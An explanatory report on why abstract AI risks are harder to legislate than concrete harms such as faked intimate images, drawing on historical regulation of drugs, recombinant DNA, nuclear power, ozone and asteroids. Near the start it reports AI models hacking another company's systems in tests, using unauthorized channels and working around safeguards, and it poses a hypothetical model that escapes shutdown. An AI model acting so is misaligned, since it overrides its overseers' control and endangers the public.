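# Why abstract AI risks are harder to regulate than concrete harms

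## What makes a risk abstract, and what the argument claims

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, agency rules and court decisions. A common argument is that regulators cope fairly well with harms they can see and count, such as faked nude photographs or biased hiring software, but badly with harms that have not happened and are hard to define, such as an AI model escaping its developer's control. If this is right, regulators are poorly equipped to deal with some of the largest potential harms.

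In this report, a concrete harm is one that people have already observed, with identifiable victims and a known mechanism. An abstract risk is a possible harm that has not occurred in the form people fear and that is hard to specify or measure. It need not be unlikely, distant or large.

Two recent American bills seem to support the argument. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models. The next year, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent. But two cases are very little evidence, and the argument combines several claims that could be true or false independently of each other.

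### Two examples

Suppose someone copies a woman's holiday photographs from social media, uses an image generator to make a nude picture of her, and posts it. Now suppose a company trains a model that evades its restrictions, keeps running where the company cannot shut it down, and causes deaths or damage on a massive scale. Asking five questions about each case shows how they differ.

| | Faked intimate image | Model that evades control and causes mass harm |
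|---|---|---|
| Has it happened? | Yes, many times | Not in full |
| Who is the victim? | The person in the picture | Nobody in particular, possibly everybody |
| Can anyone describe the act? | Yes: making or posting a sexual image of a real person without consent | Loosely; many different chains of events would fit |
| Can anyone count the harm? | Partly: images and victims, though hardly the distress | No, there are no cases to count |
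| Can anyone trace the cause? | Usually, to a person, a tool and a website, unless the poster stays anonymous | Unclear; the developer, a user and the model's own behaviour could all contribute |

Abstractness comes in degrees, and a risk can quickly become less abstract. The right-hand column reads "not in full" because part of the example has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal cybersecurity tests. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the models communicated through unauthorized channels and worked around the developers' safeguards. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) treats such attacks as established fact and AI evading human control altogether as a worry about the future. The example now has a date, a named victim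 and an act that anyone can describe, but the lasting escape and the mass harm have not happened.

### Why "near-term" does not mean "concrete"

People often divide AI problems into near-term and long-term, and assume that the near-term ones are concrete and the long-term ones abstract. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, grant that common examples of near-term problems, such as data privacy and self-driving car accidents, tend to be specific and well understood. But they find that the distinction combines at least four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Today's systems might, for instance, entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, a harm that is neither immediate nor easy to measure.

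Treating these as one scale has caused some misunderstandings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed this with a survey in which most experts did not expect such AI soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone recount, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI being close. Andrew Ng famously said that he does not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he does not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His remark is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that the problem is far away or that nobody knows enough about it to do useful work. Only the second meaning is about abstractness.

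Many present harms would also do badly on the five questions. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, gives the example of AI tools that write code. These tools are more likely to produce bugs when the code a programmer gives them already has bugs. The programmer ships the software, and most of the harm falls on users who have never heard of the tool. Each of them loses a little, they have trouble acting together, and they would struggle to show that the toolmaker was at fault. The harm is present and probable, but it has no obvious victim, no count and no clear link to a cause.

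Subtle bias works similarly. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, cites an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. No single search ruins a career, and the damage from thousands of them would be very hard to measure. *Brainrot* (2026) adds deskilling and addiction to the AI risks that policymakers overlook.

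Some harms are quite easy to specify even though they have never happened. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) gives the example of a government that watches everything its citizens do in real time and gives each of them a score. No government can do this yet, but anyone can picture it, and the European Union considered banning it in advance. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, now prohibits social scoring.

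A stranger example comes from American terrorism insurance. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, open with an official request asking insurers to suppose that a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The wind speed and direction are in there too. Insurers must then estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The event is imaginary, enormous and presumably improbable, and it is still concrete enough for an accountant to work on. (The insurers estimate what the bomb would cost if it went off. How likely it is to go off is a separate matter.)

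Of the five properties, whether a harm has already happened may therefore matter less than the argument suggests. Being able to describe the act seems to matter more, at least for a legislature that wants to prohibit something. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas on the global governance of AI, makes the related point that bans have historically worked better when they target something other than a technique, but that lawmakers then have the problem of specifying the harm they want to avoid.

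### Risks nobody can calculate

In regulation, risk ordinarily means probability multiplied by impact. Carpenter and colleagues illustrate this with liver damage from a new drug. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how it harms a patient, but not how often this drug, at this dose, will cause it, which they can learn from a trial.

A simple insurance model represents total losses over some period as X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the number of harmful events and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the size of each loss does not depend on the number of events, the expected total is the average number of events times the average loss per event. The calculation requires both averages, which researchers can estimate for the drug.

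Deep uncertainty begins where that stops working. In the milder version, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them, so they have no usable estimate for N. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might be an example. In the worse version, people cannot list the events at all. They then cannot estimate Z either, because they need some idea of what an event is to estimate the loss from it. Carpenter and colleagues think analysts are in this position with the most capable AI models, since many of the potential harms have never occurred and no one has thought of them.

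People still estimate the probability of abstract risks. AP reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. The estimate may reflect his sincere beliefs, but a regulator could not do much with it because "really, really badly" has no definition.

Some critics conclude that risk-based AI law is fundamentally mistaken. The AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and attaches heavier duties to the higher ones. Fry, drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, argues that "risk" is not a meaningful term when both the harm and its probability are unknown, and that the tiers reflect judgments about whose interests count rather than any calculation. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, objects that such laws assume regulators can list harms in advance and trace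 each one to a stable cause. He argues that harms often emerge from the interaction of models, companies, users and the regulations themselves, and that as companies adapt to the categories, the harm moves somewhere less visible.

These critiques are mostly conceptual. Fry concedes that evidence was scarce because governments had not yet fully put risk-based law into practice, and Paz reasons from the general properties of complex systems. Both critiques apply as much to discrimination by systems already in use as to future catastrophes, so they do not quite support the argument about abstract risks, which needs to distinguish the two. Fry's own description of the Act also somewhat weakens the idea that law has to wait for a calculation. The Act's "high-risk" category is a list of uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing. Legislators wrote that list without computing a probability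 for any of the uses, though it remains an open question whether they could justify it.

A harm can also become countable over time. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took over a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that make injuries from drugs comparable. Such work needs funding, and somebody has to choose which harms it covers, so some risks may be abstract partly because nobody has tried very hard to make them concrete. *Brainrot* draws on the political scientist Deborah Stone's idea that defining a problem is itself a political act, and raises concerns about how much influence the AI industry has over the definitions.

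### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulators can wait for an abstract risk to become a concrete harm, but by then the technology is harder to change. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences well (the information problem): "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the consequences are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive (the power problem). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs this dilemma with what scholars call the pacing problem, which is that legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change.

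The two examples show different sides of the bind. With faked intimate images, the information problem is largely solved, but the image generators are already in wide use. With a model that escapes control, a government could in principle still shape how companies build such models, but it does not know which requirements would help. Concrete harms are therefore easier for regulators to understand but harder to control, a difficulty that the simple version of the argument leaves out. With most technologies, regulators learn about the dangers gradually, through small accidents. If the first clear evidence of a catastrophic risk is the catastrophe itself, that information will come too late to be of use. An important point of disagreement is therefore how much warning smaller incidents like the Hugging Face attack provide.

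Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that he favoured governance that adapts as evidence comes in.

### Four claims

The argument that abstract risks are harder to regulate is really at least four claims, and each belongs to a different part of a rule's life:

- Abstract risks are harder to enact rules about. A legislature has to decide to act, and there is no victim to testify and no scandal to respond to.
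- They are harder to define. Once a legislature wants a rule, someone has to write down what it forbids or requires.
- They are harder to justify. Officials have to compare the rule's costs with benefits they cannot estimate, decide whether to act now or wait for more evidence, and later defend the choice in court.
- They are harder to enforce against. An inspector has to find out whether a company complied, when the harm may never occur whatever the company does.

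These can come apart. A ban on faked intimate images is fairly easy to define and can be miserable to enforce when the poster is anonymous and abroad. Conversely, a law could require developers to publish a safety plan, and an inspector could check in an afternoon that the plan exists, without anyone having settled what catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. (Whether the plan does any good is a harder question.)

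People who accept some or all of these claims draw opposite conclusions. Many take them as a reason to wait, and Dickinson (2026) makes the most developed case for waiting in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that legislatures cannot gather the information they would need to write good rules for a fast-moving technology, so they guess, large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and the rules are then hard to update. He would rather leave the matter to general law, such as negligence and fraud, with judges extending it case by case. But Dickinson objects to laws about particular technologies whether or not the harm is abstract, and he applies the same objection to laws about deepfakes.

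The argument also appears in shorter, more partisan versions. On the right, Bolt (2026), in *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem*, wants practical effects rather than predictions to guide policy. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) would accept light-touch legislation on core concerns. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws, and suspect that the talk of a slowdown has more to do with AI companies' finances than with safety. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is reliable enough to base policy on.

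Kolt starts from much the same difficulties and warns that they lead to neglect. He borrows Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He argues that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify, so they focus on harms that suit this kind of analysis. He saw this problem in the draft AI Act, which he thought was modelled on product safety law and therefore protected individual consumers better than institutions or whole societies. This part of his criticism is dated, because the Act as adopted includes duties concerning "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Stephen Casper and co-authors make a related argument against requiring strong proof of harm before regulating.

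Much of the disagreement between Dickinson and Kolt is about remedies. General law mostly works after someone has been injured, by letting them sue for compensation. Compensation is a plausible remedy for a faked image, though an imperfect one for the person in it. Kolt replies that some harms would be irreversible, or too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so a court would have nothing useful to award.

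## How legislatures handled earlier technologies

Earlier technologies offer a rough test of whether abstract risks are harder to regulate. Several times in the twentieth century, scientists predicted a danger that nobody had yet seen, and a legislature had to decide whether to act on the prediction. Legislatures sometimes did, but more often they passed laws after people had died.

### Why laws tend to follow disasters

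A focusing event is a sudden, visible accident or scandal that puts a problem on the political agenda. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Such events can also mobilize interest groups, some of which try to broaden the issue while others try to contain it.

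Some disasters prompt legislation much more effectively than others. In an earlier book, Birkland contrasted the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The spill did highly visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The effects of the reactor accident were intangible, the politics of nuclear power were already polarized, and the results were less concrete. So a legislature may not do much even after a serious accident if the public can see little of the harm. This could also be true of the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

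Elections give politicians a further reason to wait. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured this using American data on floods, storms, earthquakes and the like. They took the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in some 3,100 counties, and matched the results with federal disaster spending in each county and with a database of disaster damage. They split the spending into relief, such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. Then they estimated an equation of this form:

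incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

The county effect accounts for anything permanent about a place, and the year effect for anything that affected the whole country, such as an unpopular president. The coefficients b and c then show whether a county gave the president's party more votes than usual after receiving more relief, or more preparedness, than usual.

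Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but they detected no effect from preparedness spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much preparedness saves, since voters would be right to ignore it if it were a waste of money. In their data, 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so about $6.7 million in extra spending saved about $49.4 million, or about $7.37 per dollar within one four-year cycle. Preparedness measures such as levees keep working after that, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less. With 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, which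 compound to 17% and 26% over four years, the total saving per dollar is 7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or about $15.

This figure is an average, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. But from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent more than fifteen times as much on relief as on preparedness, and it is hard to believe this ratio was right.

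It is less clear why voters reward relief but not preparedness. Relief paid two or three years before an election won about as many votes as relief paid just before it, so forgetfulness alone does not explain the pattern. The best-supported explanation is that voters reward payments to individuals. Like preparedness spending, relief that went to communities, such as money for clearing debris, won no votes. Almost no preparedness money goes to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not properly test whether voters would reward such payments.

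Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that this literature has underestimated public support for prevention. They surveyed about 2,900 Americans in 2021 and 2,100 more in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should prioritize prevention and 20% chose relief, after being reminded that more spending might mean higher taxes. Respondents also gave a hypothetical governor more credit for spending on prevention than on relief. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as others.

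Both results could be right. Voters may like prevention but not reward it because they seldom hear about it. People taking a survey learn from it that a governor spent money on prevention, but in real life voters have to notice that a flood did not happen. Politicians may also misread their voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. If voters support prevention but seldom hear about it, the obstacle to early action is partly a lack of publicity, which is easier to fix than indifference.

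None of this research covers unprecedented harms. Floods are familiar and happen every year. If politicians get little credit for preventing floods, they presumably get even less for preventing something that has never happened, but none of these studies measured that.

Interest also fades quickly after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra cite polls of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as the top concern. (The questions were not quite the same, so the real drop was probably smaller.)

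### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The paper's subject, the American drug law of 1938, is a standard example.

Under the 1906 drug law, a company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Reformers introduced a replacement bill in 1933, but it was deadlocked until the autumn of 1937, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes what happened that year. The S.E. Massengill Company already sold sulfanilamide, an effective drug for streptococcal infections, as tablets and powder. After a salesman reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid, the company's chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene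 glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments.

Several medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

Selling the medicine had been legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case. The agency sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles and, with help from doctors, local officials and the press, recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. Congress passed the bill the following year, with a new section that required companies to show that a drug was safe before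 they sold it.

Ballentine's account complicates the usual explanation that concrete harm moved Congress to act. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had already killed and blinded people and was still doing so. Those harms were as concrete as the elixir's, yet Congress had not advanced the bill. Over a hundred deaths in two months from one named product had an effect that a steady series of deaths had not.

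The new section also did much more than prevent a repeat. Congress could have banned diethylene glycol in medicines. Instead it required evidence of safety for every new drug, including drugs that nobody had invented and injuries that nobody had thought of. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data, at first because she was worried about nerve damage. While she held up the application, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. A law that Congress passed because of a concrete harm turned out to protect people from an abstract one. (Thalidomide then did for another stalled bill, the Drug Amendments of 1962, what the elixir had done for the first.)

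### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Nobody had fallen ill as a result, but some of the scientists worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from, for example, a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the research could safely resume. They agreed to match containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

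The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, turned many of these principles into guidelines in June 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its NIH grants. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, Johnson (1982) reports that other federal funders also adopted the guidelines and that most companies chose to follow them. Their weakness was that privately funded laboratories had no obligation to comply.

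Local politicians were less patient. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting on the day the guidelines came out. It debated a total ban, which would have covered Harvard and MIT. Time's *Doomsday* quotes the ban's chief supporter: "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." Harvard and MIT agreed to pause the riskier work while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council allowed the work to resume under rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones.

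Congress seemed about to regulate recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1978 but passed no law, according to a timeline in NDSU's *The Recombinant DNA Debate*. One obstacle was a fight over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Another was that the science changed while the bills were under consideration. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it carried. NIH scientists then deliberately ran the feared experiment in a high-containment laboratory, putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious that way than on its own.

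NIH substantially revised the guidelines in 1978 and then changed them about every three months. According to Xconomy, the rules loosened as laboratory experience accumulated and the dangers did not appear. Congress is unlikely to amend a statute that often.

This case only partly fits the argument that abstract risks are hard to regulate. Congress failed to pass a law, but most of the relevant laboratories had rules within sixteen months of Asilomar, because one funder already had power over them and employed people who understood the work. Nobody can be sure whether the early containment prevented an accident, but the uneventful decades under looser rules suggest that the risk was probably small.

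### Nuclear power

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 and required them to obtain a licence. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, but it could not reliably estimate how likely such an accident was. Insurers would not cover losses on anything like that scale, and companies would not build reactors without cover. Later that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the total liability for an accident at $560 million and committed the government to paying most of it.

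This statute addressed a harm that had never happened, and Congress passed it promptly, but it mainly protected the industry. A legislature can act quite easily on an abstract risk when a well-organized group wants the law.

The attempt to put a probability on such accidents came later. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in October 1975, was the work of a large team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. They examined two American reactors, and their reasoning ran roughly as follows:

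1. Choose something that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often it happens.
2. List the safety systems that should respond, in order. Each either works or fails, so the possibilities branch into a tree.
3. For each system, work backwards to the component failures that would disable it, such as a stuck valve or a pump that does not start. Engineers have records of how often valves stick.
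4. Multiply the probabilities along each branch, and add up the branches that end in a melted core.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building fails one time in 10. The whole sequence happens 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 times a year, or once in a million years. This technique, now known as probabilistic risk assessment, lets analysts estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened, because such an accident can consist of small failures that happen often.

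Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary suggested that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as meteorites were.

Critics objected to how the study multiplied failure probabilities. If each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000, both fail together one time in a million only if the failures are independent. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to check for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation, and the fire disabled many of the emergency systems at once. Rasmussen's team had tried to allow for such common causes, but it could not include accident sequences that no one had thought of. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the study's estimates were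 too high or too low, but it thought the method was sound and urged the NRC to use it more.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and said it did not consider the study's overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, a small loss of coolant and a series of operator mistakes destroyed much of the reactor core at Three Mile Island. The study had named small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, so its ranking of the dangers held up better than its overall estimate.

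There is now some operating experience to compare with the totals. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactor cores in roughly 14,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide up to 2011, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison is crude because designs and regulators differed widely between countries. But three of the five cores melted because of the same earthquake and tsunami, which is the kind of dependence the critics were worried about.

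In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals under which the possibility of a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to either a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death or their risk of fatal cancer. These goals guide the regulator, and a plant does not lose its licence for missing them. Congress never voted on the 0.1% figure, because the Atomic Energy Act requires only "adequate protection" of the public and leaves the commission to decide what that means.

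### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a prediction that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, though nobody had yet observed this happening. Ozone shields people from the radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so Molina and Rowland argued that they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

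In 1977 Congress acted on the prediction that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer. It amended the Clean Air Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger public health. This wording applies even if no one has yet been harmed. In 1978 federal agencies used their existing powers over chemicals and consumer products to ban CFCs from most spray cans. Manufacturers objected that the theory was unproven, much the same complaint tobacco companies had made, but other propellants and simple pumps were cheap, and many customers had already switched.

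Progress then stopped because refrigerators, air conditioners and foams had no such easy replacement for CFCs. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2 and 4% in 1984. In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third, which none of the models had predicted.

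Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at 1986 levels and then halve them by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. Members had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

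The Montreal Protocol limits the tonnage of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each one destroys. A limit on skin cancers would have been impossible to enforce, and the treaty doesn't include one. It also requires governments to review the chemical limits regularly against new science. As the evidence against CFCs became conclusive, governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 condition around 2066.

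The 1977 statute is a better example of acting before the harm than the Montreal Protocol, which people often cite. By 1987, the protocol's negotiators knew about a hole in the ozone layer, even if they did not yet know what had caused it.

### Nanotechnology and asteroids

Congress has also responded to abstract risks by funding research instead of regulating. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, raised two very different fears. One was that tiny self-replicating machines would consume everything around them, a scenario described in Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). The other was that people would inhale new kinds of particle that damaged their lungs.

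The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for research and set no limits on what anyone could make or sell. It required the government to look into environmental and ethical concerns. It also required a study of the responsible development of nanotechnology, with topics that included self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence.

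The self-replicating machines that some people feared from nanotechnology have not appeared, but nanoparticles posed a more ordinary problem. In 2008 researchers injected long carbon nanotubes into mice and saw inflammation like that caused by asbestos. The EPA dealt with nanotubes case by case under existing chemicals law, and in 2017 it required companies to report on the nanoscale materials they made. A general rule would have been hard to write, because "nano" describes a size, and materials of the same size can be harmless or toxic. Paying for research was therefore a reasonable response, though in the early years only a few per cent of federal nanotechnology funding went to health and safety.

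Congress had a far clearer idea of the risk from asteroids. No large asteroid has struck a city in recorded history, but astronomers can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often impacts happen, and physicists can estimate what an impact would do. The focusing event came in July 1994, when pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left scars as large as the Earth. A House committee promptly asked NASA for a plan to search for threatening objects. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, which it reached a few years late.

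In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder target by law: to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. It did not provide enough money, and by the deadline NASA had found fewer than half. In 2013 a much smaller object exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's budget for the search roughly doubled the next year, to about $40 million. Congress evidently found it easier to pass a mandate about an abstract risk than to fund the work, much as Healy and Malhotra's findings would suggest.

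### What the early laws had in common

| Case | Harm observed before the rule? | What governments did | Measurable quantity | Few producers | Cheap substitutes | Body able to do the science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested medicines | Yes, over 100 deaths | Required proof of safety before sale | Toxicity in tests | No | Yes, tablets | FDA |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Attached conditions to grants; bills failed | Partly: whether bacteria survive and infect | Few laboratories at first | Partly: weakened bacteria | NIH |
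| Nuclear power | No mass-casualty accident | Licensed plants and capped liability; set numerical goals later | Estimated accident frequency | Yes | No | NRC and its predecessor |
| Ozone | Not in 1977; partly by 1987 | Banned most spray-can uses, then cut production | Tonnes of CFCs | Yes | Spray cans first, other uses later | NASA, universities and others |
| Nanotechnology | No | Funded research | No agreed measure of hazard | No | Depends on the material | Split between agencies |
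| Asteroids | No large impact on a city | Ordered surveys | Size and orbit | Nobody to regulate | Not applicable | NASA |

The six cases differ in so many ways that they would fit almost any theory, so the most useful comparison is probably within the ozone case. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans within four years of the first warning, but took another decade to agree to broader cuts. Spray cans and refrigerators released the same gases and posed the same risk, so the abstractness of that risk cannot explain the gap. The price of substitutes explains much of it.

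Having something to measure also seems to matter, because a legislature can limit tonnes of a gas much more easily than it can limit "nanotechnology". Rules are easier to check and negotiate when there are few producers. Nuclear power got strict licensing even though it had no cheap substitute, but the federal government had a monopoly on the technology until 1954, so no unregulated industry existed to resist the rules. Nearly every case in the table had scientific capacity, so comparing them reveals little about how much it helps. The recombinant DNA case suggests that it helps a good deal with loosening rules that turn out to be too strict.

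Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, share only some of these features. Few companies make them, and the computation used to train them is measurable. But no cheap substitute offers the same abilities without the same risks, and computation is a much less certain measure of danger than tonnes of CFCs are.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the size of the table. People remember predictions that came true, such as ozone depletion, and ones that caused a famous argument, such as recombinant DNA, but they forget most of the others. In 1969 a scientist warned in *Nature* that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert the world's oceans into more of itself, and he urged his colleagues to treat it as extremely dangerous. Within a few years chemists had established that polywater was ordinary water with impurities. No legislature had acted, and the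 episode rarely comes up in discussions of technology policy.

Successful precautions can also go unrecognized, because the harm never happens and the warning later looks like a false alarm. Nobody has a complete list of the harms that scientists have feared, so nobody knows what share of them were real, and legislators can't tell from the famous cases how often early action was worthwhile.

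## Defining a harm that has not happened

Once a legislature decides to act on a warning, it has to define what the law covers. Companies should be able to tell from the wording, in advance, whether they are breaking the law, and regulators should be able to tell when they may step in. The wording also has to remain applicable as the technology changes, and AI can change fast enough to make a bill outdated before it comes into force.

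Clearly worded rules often become outdated. A ban on training a model with more than 10,000 chips would be clear but would become useless as chips got faster. A ban on unreasonably dangerous models would never go out of date, but few developers would know what it forbids.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish precise rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from open-ended standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the real difference is when somebody works out the details. A legislature or agency does this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court does it for a standard afterwards. Until then, drivers have to guess what counts as excessive.

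A rule usually costs more to write than a standard but less to use. If it costs F more to write and saves s each time someone follows or applies it, it becomes cheaper overall after F / s uses. Suppose that choosing a speed limit costs an extra $1 million in research and argument, and saves drivers, police and courts an average of $1 a journey. The limit pays for itself after a million journeys. Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that is frequent and fairly uniform. If the conduct varies a lot, a simple rule will fit many cases badly, and a rule detailed enough to fit them all is expensive to write.

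People post faked intimate images often and in much the same way, so a rule makes sense. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they keep changing their methods, so Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard. But standards get much of their meaning from cases. Courts could work out what "reasonable care" requires of drivers because they saw thousands of crashes. A catastrophe that has never happened produces no cases, so developers might never learn what the standard requires, or learn it only after the disaster.

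One way around this is for experts to set the standard before anything goes wrong. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would license independent organizations to judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for doing this instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. But the assessors would still need ways to measure the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposal for governing frontier AI, pointed out that loss of control and several other dangers have no agreed evaluation methods. That proposal left a government body to develop the methods later with the companies whose models it would evaluate.

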